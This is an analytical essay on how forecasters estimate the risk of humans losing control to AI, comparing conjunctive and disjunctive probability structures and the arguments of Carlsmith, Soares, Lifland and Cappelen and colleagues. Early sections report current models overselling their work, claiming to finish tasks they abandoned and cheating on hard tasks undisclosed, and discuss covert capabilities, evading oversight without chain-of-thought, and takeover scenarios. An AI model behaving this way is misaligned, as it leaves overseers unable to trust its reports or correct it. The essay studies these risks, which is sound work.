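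Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on a similar limitation. The first claim in its misalignment section is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because finding no sign of a serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one if a model can't hide misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence if it can. One limitation Anthropic lists is that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

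Models' ability to do long tasks without writing out any reasoning has grown faster than expected. A group of researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long these tasks could get, measured by the time they take a person. Their median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, which is about different models, and planning a takeover would take a person longer than half an hour. But it is a bad sign for any safety argument that depends on models continuing to reason where people can see it.

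A misaligned system that would take control if nobody were reading its notes belongs in the containment branch. Some of the safety that people now attribute to models' weakness is due to monitoring. A forecaster who counts that safety towards both h and c will overestimate the chance that humans keep control.

### Misaligned models that are low-risk

Greenblatt thinks current AI systems are clearly misaligned. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he describes models that oversell their work, stop early while claiming to have finished, and cheat on very hard tasks without making clear that they cheated. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. He would consider a colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. He acknowledges that he gives models harder tasks than most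 users do and leaves them to work alone for longer.

He guesses that training rewarded work that looked good, especially where checking was difficult, and left the models with a jumble of habits that make them appear successful. He doesn't think they are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging anyone. When he asks a model whether it followed all its instructions, it typically admits immediately that it didn't. Such a model probably doesn't meet Carlsmith's conditions about goals, because it seems to have few goals beyond getting through the current task.

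Training could change this. Greenblatt expects that companies will probably train models on real work, including long-running tasks. A model might then learn to care about whether its results still look good months later, and to tamper with whatever would expose them. If it were also much more capable, taking over might be the most reliable way to keep looking successful. He gives about a 70% chance that the exact problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, but thinks similar ones will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer.

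In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, described the risk from existing models as "low", as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. But he also put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

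These claims are all consistent. Greenblatt is describing how current models behave, and Hubinger's "low" refers to how much harm they could do. This branch describes models that are both misaligned and low-risk. Hubinger's 10% covers the next ten years, including systems that don't exist yet and that AI may help to build. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% in the first year and grew by half every year after that, the total over ten years would be about 11%, with roughly a third of it coming from the final year. Someone who believed this could truthfully call today's risk low and still be very worried about the decade.

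### Is today's world on this branch?

This branch mostly holds for now. Current models are misaligned in Greenblatt's sense, and none has come close to taking over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 international safety report's judgement that existing systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That list already looks a little dated, because the 2026 incidents, including the four in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), have since shown that models can get into real systems.

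Anthropic's own ratings of the risk from misalignment have also risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Its spring 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview still called the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and said Anthropic would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

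These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and the outside check on the August rating was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Still, a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its own models, so the direction of the change is more convincing than the exact wording.

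None of this gives a forecaster much reason to choose a high h. A branch of the tree describes how the whole forecast period turns out, but so far the world has only had systems too weak to threaten human control. Experience with them is weak evidence about whether strong misaligned systems would have modest goals. The best evidence for a lasting reason is Greenblatt's impression that current models have no coherent long-term aims, and he expects that to become less reliable as companies train models on longer tasks.

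### Where to count an indifferent AI

Some harmless systems are hard to assign to a single branch. An AI that doesn't care about people is no threat if it only wants to do obscure mathematics on the computers it already has, and a forecaster can count it as either aligned or non-threatening. The same indifference would be extremely dangerous in an AI that wanted to cover the planet in solar panels, because people would be in the way.

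Carlsmith's definition causes a similar problem with current models. He defines alignment in terms of power-seeking, so a coding agent that lies about its work but never seeks power could count as aligned in his tree. Greenblatt would call the same agent misaligned, so the two could put it in different branches even if they agreed on every fact about its behaviour.

How forecasters classify indifferent systems can greatly change the size of the branches. In the superforecasters' tree, given that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, alignment has a 42% share and non-threatening misalignment 43.5%. If a third of the second share consists of indifferent systems, counting them as aligned raises alignment to 56.5% and lowers non-threatening misalignment to 29%. The chance of losing control is 0.7% either way. Someone who looked only at the alignment figures would think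 that a forecaster who counted indifferent systems as aligned had much more faith in alignment research. Comparing the sum of the two branches is safer because it is 85.5% under both classifications.

Relabelling a system as aligned doesn't make it any safer, though. If the AI that loves mathematics leaves people alone only because it can't get more computers, it will no longer have that reason once it can.

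## Conjunctive and disjunctive framings of the same risk

Forecasters who agree about every branch can still disagree about how the branches combine. In the three-branch tree, humans lose control only if alignment fails, the misaligned systems are dangerous, and containment fails. Some researchers think it is closer to the truth to say that humans will keep control only if many things all go right.

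The EA Forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines the two structures. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

A conjunctive account of losing control is also a disjunctive account of keeping it. If humans lose control only when every safeguard fails, one working safeguard is enough to keep it. The table shows how much the probability of losing control differs between conjunctive and disjunctive accounts, given three independent safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working.

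| Humans lose control if | Chance of losing control | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards fail | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| At least two fail | 50% | 50% |
| Any one fails | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Raising one safeguard's probability of success from 50% to 60% would lower the chance of losing control by only 2.5 percentage points in either row. Moving from the top row to the bottom row would raise it by 75 points. A forecaster could therefore spend months refining the probabilities and still be badly wrong because they chose the wrong structure.

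Engineers represent such structures with fault trees, which date from work at Bell Labs in the 1960s. According to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023), the most common connections are the AND gate, where all the inputs must occur, the OR gate, where one is enough, and the k/N gate, where at least k out of N must occur. These are the three rows of the table. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied fault trees to AI. Engineers can usually agree on which gate goes where for a bridge or a reactor, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risks as well as the numbers.

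### Soares's objection to the six premises

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, thinks Carlsmith is wrong to treat catastrophe as the outcome that requires several things to all happen. Soares thinks avoiding catastrophe is the outcome that requires this. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he first describes the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability around 50%. This pushes the total towards 1 in 8 with three steps, and towards 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, with six. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects this habit.

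Carlsmith's report also had a version of the argument phrased in terms of good outcomes, because some readers think it is more rigorous to give low probabilities to whatever claim is in front of them. Soares replies that rephrasing doesn't help with his own complaint. A good outcome at any one step is enough for survival in that version, so answers near 50% now push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. He wants to see a list of things that must all go right, and he offers a short one. For humanity to survive until 2070, it needs:

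- at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
- an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%);
- researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it (60%).

Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says the numbers aren't his own and only show what such an argument looks like.

Suppose a reader accepts both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and this 22.5% for survival. Together, the two figures cover only 27.5% of futures. In the other 72.5%, at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false, but humanity also lacks at least one item on the survival list. Carlsmith's calculation counts nearly all of these futures as survival, while the survival list counts them all as catastrophe. Either choice needs a justification that the calculations don't provide.

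Carlsmith replied that no general rule can determine which structure to use, because some claims really are more conjunctive than others. For example, winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning while a shark is eating you requires several unlikely events. He thought his own premises were close to necessary, since almost any AI catastrophe scenario involves large-scale damage and full disempowerment. He doubted that the scenarios his premises leave out account for anything like half of the risk.

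He also doubted that the three survival conditions are all necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. A small formula shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that all the conditions hold, and r the chance of surviving if at least one doesn't. Assuming that humanity always survives when they all hold:

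P(survival) = q + (1 − q)r

With q at 22.5%, the chance of survival is 22.5% if r is zero, 38% if r is 20%, and 61% if r is 50%. The list of conditions gives a value for q but not for r, and the conclusion depends heavily on both.

Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith seems to come mainly from different beliefs about AI rather than from the structure of the argument. Soares gave off-the-cuff probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises that multiply to 69%, about 14 times the figure Carlsmith reached with the same structure. For a shorter version with three premises, his answers give 77%. He attributes the gap between his two totals to the number of steps and thinks both are too low.

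### What Soares thinks has to go right

Soares gave a much longer list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI in our lifetimes at more than 90%. People kept telling him that his forecast must depend on an unlikely combination of events, and he wanted to explain why he thinks humanity needs such a combination to survive.

His conditions fall into three groups: the state of the world, technical work on alignment, and the organisations that build AGI. The table summarises each condition and gives the most plausible way for humans to keep control if it is not met.

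| Soares's condition | How humans might manage without it |
|---|---|
| A workable plan exists for using early AGI to stop anyone else's from destroying the world, and a leading organisation adopts it | Most other systems are aligned or containable, so nobody needs such a plan |
| That organisation has time to build, align and deploy its system | Alignment adds little time |
| Governments don't get in its way | Governments also block the dangerous projects |
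| Alignment researchers do productive work that shapes how developers build AGI | Ordinary training is enough |
| They foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it | Containment holds while they fix the problems they missed |
| Their work can run in parallel, or they have plenty of time | AI systems speed up the research |
| They do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, or nobody deploys a misaligned one while they finish | Weaker systems turn out to be similar enough to learn from |
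| The first teams to reach AGI care about alignment in the right way | The law makes them act as if they did |
| Their managers can tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure | Alignment is so easy that most solutions work |
| Staff notice warning signs and have enough standing for others to listen | Outside evaluators notice and can act |
| The team doesn't split up or leak its technology and ideas | Whoever gets the technology also aligns it |

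None of the conditions is strictly necessary, but the entries in the right-hand column repeatedly depend on alignment being easy, containment holding for long enough, or governments stepping in. Someone who thinks all three are unlikely will consider most of the conditions necessary in practice, while someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can disregard about half of them.

Soares accepts some of this. He calls the list a toy model and says that good enough technical solutions might make up for badly run teams or a lack of global coordination. People might also avoid the problem altogether, for example by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. He doesn't multiply the conditions' probabilities either, and he expects the conditions to succeed or fail together, because the same competence helps with all of them. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks humanity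 lacks this competence, and his chief example is the US government's response to COVID, which included banning private tests.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, a premise missing from his list. In the three-branch tree, his list is mostly about a, the chance that alignment is solved in time. If a is 10% but h and c keep their illustrative values of 30% and 50%, the chance of losing control is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. To get above 90%, a forecaster must also believe that misaligned systems are nearly always dangerous and that containment nearly always fails.

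Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the missing premise by arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. Only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional at Go and the last time a professional beat the best program. AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the game after roughly three days of training. Bensinger calls this a strong hint rather than a proof, but even "strong hint" may overstate the evidence, because a Go program can play millions of practice games under exact rules, while an AI system planning a takeover would have to succeed without being able to rehearse in the real world.

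Soares had defended part of the same premise in an earlier exchange with Carlsmith about whether a first disaster would help people prevent a second. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a survivable disaster might never come. He didn't expect people to learn much from one anyway, because COVID did about $10 trillion of damage and governments still hadn't stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but answered that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries would ban research and threaten to bomb one another's computing centres.

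Soares agreed that such an extreme case might be enough, but thought it very unlikely to happen. He and Carlsmith disagree about whether containment after an incident is a real alternative when everything else has failed. If a survivable disaster rarely comes first, the correction step in Carlsmith's argument offers little protection.

### Avoiding disaster or reaching safety

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks its premises lead readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He compares this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for a position from which they will probably win.

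One such position might be a world where the major developers have agreed to slow down, weaker aligned systems watch for dangerous new ones, and researchers are making fast progress on alignment. If people are still containing a powerful misaligned system when the forecast ends in 2070, that would be a success under Carlsmith's argument because no catastrophe has happened yet, but humanity would still be in danger by Lifland's standard.

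Lifland accepts that the two approaches should give the same answer if people think carefully enough, but he expects people to underestimate the risk when the question is about avoiding catastrophe. This is partly because they imagine one AI system, or one group of them, and forget how many developers there will be. If each of 20 developers independently has a 3% chance of deploying a system that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one does so is about 46%. A lasting safe state requires that none of them does, now or later. When safety is that hard to reach, some of Carlsmith's premises may warrant very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give because they sound overconfident.

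Carlsmith replied that asking about a good final state would bring in too much else, such as humans misusing aligned systems or a pandemic unrelated to AI killing everyone. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland conceded that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope. These concessions narrow their disagreement, since a forecaster can ask about lasting human control without also asking whether the future will be good.

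Lifland's own answers to the six premises multiply to 30%. He agreed with Carlsmith about the first and last and gave higher probabilities for the other four:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 75% |
| High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 90% |
| Full disempowerment | 40% | 80% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
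| All six | 5% | 30% |

If APS systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them, Lifland's answers imply a 54% chance that humans lose control, compared with 10.4% for Carlsmith. Lifland, like Soares, got a high figure from a conjunctive argument, so the structure doesn't force a low one, though it may still influence readers who haven't thought about the subject for as long.

### Four survival stories

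Cappelen and colleagues start from the same question as Soares, how humanity might survive, but give survival the opposite structure. They treat safety as layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger gets through every layer, so one layer that holds is enough. They have four layers:

1. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI.
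2. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
3. In alignment, powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
4. In oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that do want to.

Cappelen and colleagues argue against a technical plateau partly because AI systems can help to improve AI systems, so progress may speed itself up. They add that AI might not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous, since millions of systems of roughly human ability could be enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Sceptics answer that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles might slow progress for decades, but probably not for the few thousand years their forecast covers.

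A cultural plateau also has to last that long. Governments might ban only systems more powerful than existing ones, though the line would be hard to draw, or they might ban machine learning altogether. They could enforce a ban by monitoring the specialised chips that developers need. But many people don't believe the danger is real, the rewards for building AI are large, and no country wants to stop while its rivals continue. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could help overcome these obstacles, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. They admit that none of their historical examples has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

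The other two layers face the problems of conflicting goals and accumulating failures covered in earlier sections. With four layers, the multiplication rule gives:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau and alignment fails)

Cappelen and colleagues consider five imaginary forecasters. The first four rows of this table give the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones fail, and the last row gives the resulting chance of destruction.

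| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

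These figures are correct, but the paper makes three related mistakes. It describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, and puts the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316. A figure of 24% would require a 30% chance of success per layer. The paper also claims that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is actually the ratio between their chances of destruction, which are 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. Their chances of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, so the optimist's is about 2.9 times as high. The caption under the original table multiplies the chances that the layers succeed instead of the chances that they fail, which would give the strong optimist a 65.6% chance of destruction and the pessimist 0.01%.

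These slips don't affect the paper's main conclusion, that the risk is significant and probably at least 5%. To support it, Cappelen and colleagues suppose that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75% chance of working. They conclude that optimists must be quite confident in particular survival stories.

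The arithmetic is right, but 75% is easier to reach than it sounds, because two layers with a 50% chance each are enough. With four layers, a forecaster needs to give each only about a 53% chance of working to put the risk below 5%. Someone who thinks every layer is slightly more likely to work than not can therefore call the risk small without strong confidence in any single layer.

The argument is much stronger for a reader who doubts the plateaus. If the plateaus have only a 20% chance of working between them, keeping the risk below 5% requires about a 94% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds, or 75% for each. An optimist then needs the kind of confidence that Cappelen and colleagues had in mind. After the progress of the past few years, 20% seems more reasonable than 80%, at least for a forecast that runs to 2070.

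### Is one working layer really enough?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions the idea that one layer can save humanity. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), she distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from one that builds up gradually, drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A financial crisis is an example of the gradual kind. No single bank causes it, but years of small changes leave the system so fragile that one shock can bring it down. Similarly, fairly limited AI spread across government, finance and the military could make society fragile. Humanity could therefore still be in trouble even if AI science hits a plateau and the first layer holds.

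Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in December 2025 that if limited systems could cause extinction over hundreds of years, they would count as extremely powerful, so there would have been no technical plateau. This keeps the argument valid, because a plateau now guarantees safety by definition, but it also makes a plateau less likely. A forecaster who gave a plateau a 50% chance while imagining only that AI stops improving should lower that number.

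The list of survival stories may also be too short. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a world of many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to the present, in which no single human can destroy humanity and large groups find it hard to agree to try. Humans wouldn't be overseeing these systems in any normal sense. Even if the definition of oversight were broadened to include such a world, a forecaster who hadn't thought of it would still leave it out of the estimate.

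Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the chance of doom, because people may overlook ways to survive. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, as Carlsmith said of his 5%. Dung recommends using both and checking that they agree. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's 0.01% would have a lower bound 500 times as high as the upper bound, so at least one set of answers would have to change. The bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right. Even a complete list can give an answer that is too high or too low if its probabilities are overconfident.

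Cappelen and colleagues accept that their model gives an upper bound and are willing to add a fifth story for worlds with many AI systems. They doubt they have missed much, arguing that if you list all the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, the real reason will rarely be something else. This reasoning works for parties because most people have plenty of experience with them, but nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI.

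Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number on a layer for unknown stories. Grossi starts with the moderate optimist's 6.25% and adds such a layer as a fifth, with a 50% chance of success, which halves the risk to about 3.1%. If that layer then turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to about 0.4%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

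In a world with many AI systems, the chance of keeping control also depends on how many of them must be aligned. Suppose five developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an aligned system. If a single misaligned system can take over, all five developers must succeed, and the chance of that is 33%. If three aligned systems are enough to hold back the other two, the chance rises to 94%. If one aligned system is enough to hold back the other four, it is over 99.9%.

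Cappelen and colleagues mention several reasons for choosing the stricter requirement. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, destroying humanity might be much easier than protecting it, and alignment might make systems weaker. The choice of requirement therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, which is a factual question that forecasters can't settle by reasoning about probability trees.

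### Which steps are necessary and which are alternatives

To test whether a step is necessary, a forecaster can imagine that it fails while everything else goes as well as it plausibly could. If humans would still have a reasonable chance of keeping control, the step is part of one of several possible routes. If they would almost certainly lose control, the step is necessary, and the forecaster should multiply by its probability.

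By this test, routes to safety are usually alternatives, while the steps within each route are usually all necessary. Alignment, for example, has four requirements that must all be met, and stopping a rogue system requires both detecting and disabling it. A ban on AI research combines necessary steps with alternative ways to achieve them. Cappelen and colleagues think decision-makers must be convinced of the danger, judge that it outweighs the benefits, and manage to coordinate. All this could happen in at least three ways: public debate, persuasion by AI systems themselves, or an accident.

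The EA Forum page makes the same point about disasters, which might happen if two conditions both hold or if a third does. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of disaster is 62.5%. A purely conjunctive model would underestimate it at 12.5%, and a purely disjunctive one would overestimate it at 87.5%.

A simplified tree for human control shows how much the mixture matters. Suppose alignment has four requirements and containment has two, and each requirement has an 80% chance of being met. The example leaves out harmless misalignment and treats the requirements as independent.

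| Structure | Chance that humans keep control |
|---|---|
| All six requirements are necessary | 26% |
| Either the four for alignment or the two for containment are enough | 79% |
| Any one requirement is enough | Over 99.9% |

Only the middle row is believable. Putting the six requirements in a single list and multiplying their probabilities gives the top row, which is the risk with a list like Soares's, while counting every helpful measure as a separate layer of safety gives the bottom row.

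The strongest part of Soares's case is that some requirements belong to more than one route. Managers who can't tell a real solution from a fake one will approve both bad alignment methods and monitors that don't work. If the ability to tell them apart is one of the four requirements for alignment and also one of the two for containment, the chance of keeping control falls from 79% to 72%. The more requirements the routes share, the closer the estimate gets to that of a single list in which everything must go right.

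Soares thinks nearly every route depends on a competence that humanity doesn't have. Carlsmith pointed out that some kinds of incompetence might help. People are often suspicious of strange new technology and overreact to small accidents, which could lead a government to ban powerful AI, even if for bad reasons.

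## How dependence and the number of steps change the headline estimate

Even with the right structure, a forecaster can enter the wrong numbers. Soares's complaint that people give every step a probability near 50% is part of a longer criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works. In 2016 Yudkowsky described how someone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing the stages it must pass through, giving each one a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplying the probabilities together. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

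### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had got through four. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

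Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts go wrong in three ways. One is that forecasters don't update enough on the earlier stages. If Trump has won four stages, he is a stronger candidate than Silver thought in August, so his chance of winning the fifth should be higher than it seemed then. Even forecasters who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through one.

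Forecasters also treat stages as necessary when they aren't. Silver's last stage was an "endgame" at the party convention, but the Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight.

The third problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets' 74%, a forecaster would have had to assign about 90% to one of the remaining stages and 80% to the other. Without the markets as evidence, those numbers would have seemed overconfident.

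Replacing the combined 25% from Silver's last two probabilities with the markets' 74% raises his original forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. That is a threefold error, but Trump would still have been a long shot in August, and Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable. Some of the gap between 25% and 74% also comes from things nobody could have known in August, such as how well Trump's rivals would campaign.

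The multiplication rule is still valid, so "fallacy" is a slightly misleading name. If the product is too low, either an input was too low or the event could have happened without all of the stages. Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never reasoning this way.

His other example was an estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future technology will revive people whose bodies were frozen. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he assumed that society had not collapsed when he estimated the chance of the cryonics company going out of business. He had also looked for alternative routes to revival and found none that were at all likely. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb what they would mean.

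Kaufman thinks the method is generally good and points out that businesses use it all the time. An online shop might estimate what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in their basket, and what share of those will pay. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a shop can measure each rate among the customers who reached that step, so its rates are already conditional. Nobody can measure how often humans contain misaligned systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method constantly. Their experience is more relevant because they also had to guess their inputs, though usually for events much closer in time.

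### One fact that affects every safeguard

An example with made-up numbers shows how much failing to update can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and humans have three safeguards. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, and in either case the safeguards fail independently of each other.

Overall, each safeguard fails half the time. Three fully independent safeguards with that failure rate would all fail in 12.5% of worlds. Here the chance is much higher:

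P(all three fail) = 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The difficulty of alignment is a common cause, so the safeguards tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying their failure probabilities still gives the right answer if the forecaster updates after each failure. In this example, each safeguard fails with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it isn't. The first safeguard fails with probability 0.5. Its failure raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 90%, so the second then fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After two failures alignment is almost certainly hard, and the third fails with probability 0.89.

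0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

A forecaster who sees the need to update but raises the last two numbers only to 0.65 and 0.7 will get 23%.

If these safeguards are the three branches of the tree, the correct inputs are a = 0.5, h = 0.18 and c = 0.11. Containment would work in half of all worlds, but c is much lower because it applies only after the other two routes have failed, which happens almost entirely in worlds where alignment is hard.

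Dependence doesn't always increase the risk. The next table compares the two cases for each of the structures in the previous section.

| Humans lose control if | Independent safeguards | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| At least two fail | 50% | 50% |
| Any one fails | 87.5% | 63.5% |

Ignoring dependence makes an estimate too optimistic when one working safeguard is enough, but too pessimistic when humans need all three. In the second case, failures that occur together affect fewer scenarios than failures that occur separately. Multiplying the separate probabilities in a long list of things that must go right, like Soares's, therefore overstates the danger if the items tend to succeed together.

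A common cause also changes which measures are worth taking. With independent safeguards, adding a fourth that also fails half the time would halve the risk, from 12.5% to about 6%. With the common cause, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would only reduce the risk from 36.5% to 32.8%. Reducing the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 40% would lower the risk more, to 29.2%. People can try to reduce that chance by looking for an approach to building AI that makes alignment easier, although they can't change the problem's inherent difficulty.

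A forecaster can make the common cause the first fork in the tree instead of adjusting every conditional probability. They would estimate the chance that alignment is hard, then estimate how likely each safeguard is to work if it is hard and if it isn't. Most people will find it easier to judge how well containment would work if alignment is hard than how well it would work given that two other safeguards have failed.

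### Do the reviewers' answers show dependence?

About a dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for some or all of his premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. One analysis of their answers across the six premises found that reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the others higher probabilities too, with positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises.

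The mostly positive correlations are suggestive at best. If each had an independent 50% chance of being positive, at least 13 of the 15 would be positive only about 0.4% of the time, but they aren't independent, because all 15 come from the same few people's answers. The analysis also spread two combined figures from Soares evenly over five premises, which gave a very pessimistic reviewer high answers for all five.

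A more basic problem is that a correlation between people's answers is different from a correlation between events. Suppose two reviewers both think two premises are independent, but one gives each premise a probability of 10% and the other gives each 90%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but this may be because one reviewer is more pessimistic or because they read the premises differently.

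The correlation does matter to a third person who can't tell which reviewer is right. One reviewer gives each premise a 10% chance of being true, which implies a 1% chance that both are, while the other gives each premise 90%, which implies 81%. Someone who trusts the reviewers equally should average the 1% and 81% to get 41%. Averaging their answers to each premise first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to only 25%. For this person the premises are dependent, because learning that the first is true is a reason to trust the reviewer with the higher estimates about the second.

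The effect grows with more premises. Suppose an optimist gives each of four premises 20%, a pessimist gives each 90%, and a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the optimist is right. The reader's probability for any single premise is 34%, and multiplying 34% by itself four times over gives 1.3%. But if the first three premises come true, the reader should become about 96% confident that the pessimist is right and give the fourth premise 87%. The correct probability for all four is about 13%, ten times what simple multiplication gives.

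This assumes that being right about one premise makes somebody more reliable about the next. People who expected capable AI agents early have done well on Carlsmith's first premise. That is some reason to listen to them about the others, but predicting how fast AI will improve is a different skill from predicting whether governments would manage to stop a rogue system.

### How the number of steps changes the answer

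If people give every step about the same probability, the overall estimate depends on how many steps there are. At 80% each, three steps give 51% and six give 26%. Someone who splits each of three steps in two would need to raise the individual probabilities to about 89% to keep the overall estimate at 51%. Few people will do that if 80% already feels like a confident answer.

Pessimists can make the same mistake. Suppose an argument lists 24 things that developers must get right before AI systems become too powerful to correct, and gives them a 95% chance at each. Multiplying these gives a 29% chance of getting all 24 right. For a 90% chance overall, developers would need about 99.6% at each step. That sounds absurdly confident if the 24 things are separate problems, but much less so if one good method solves most of them.

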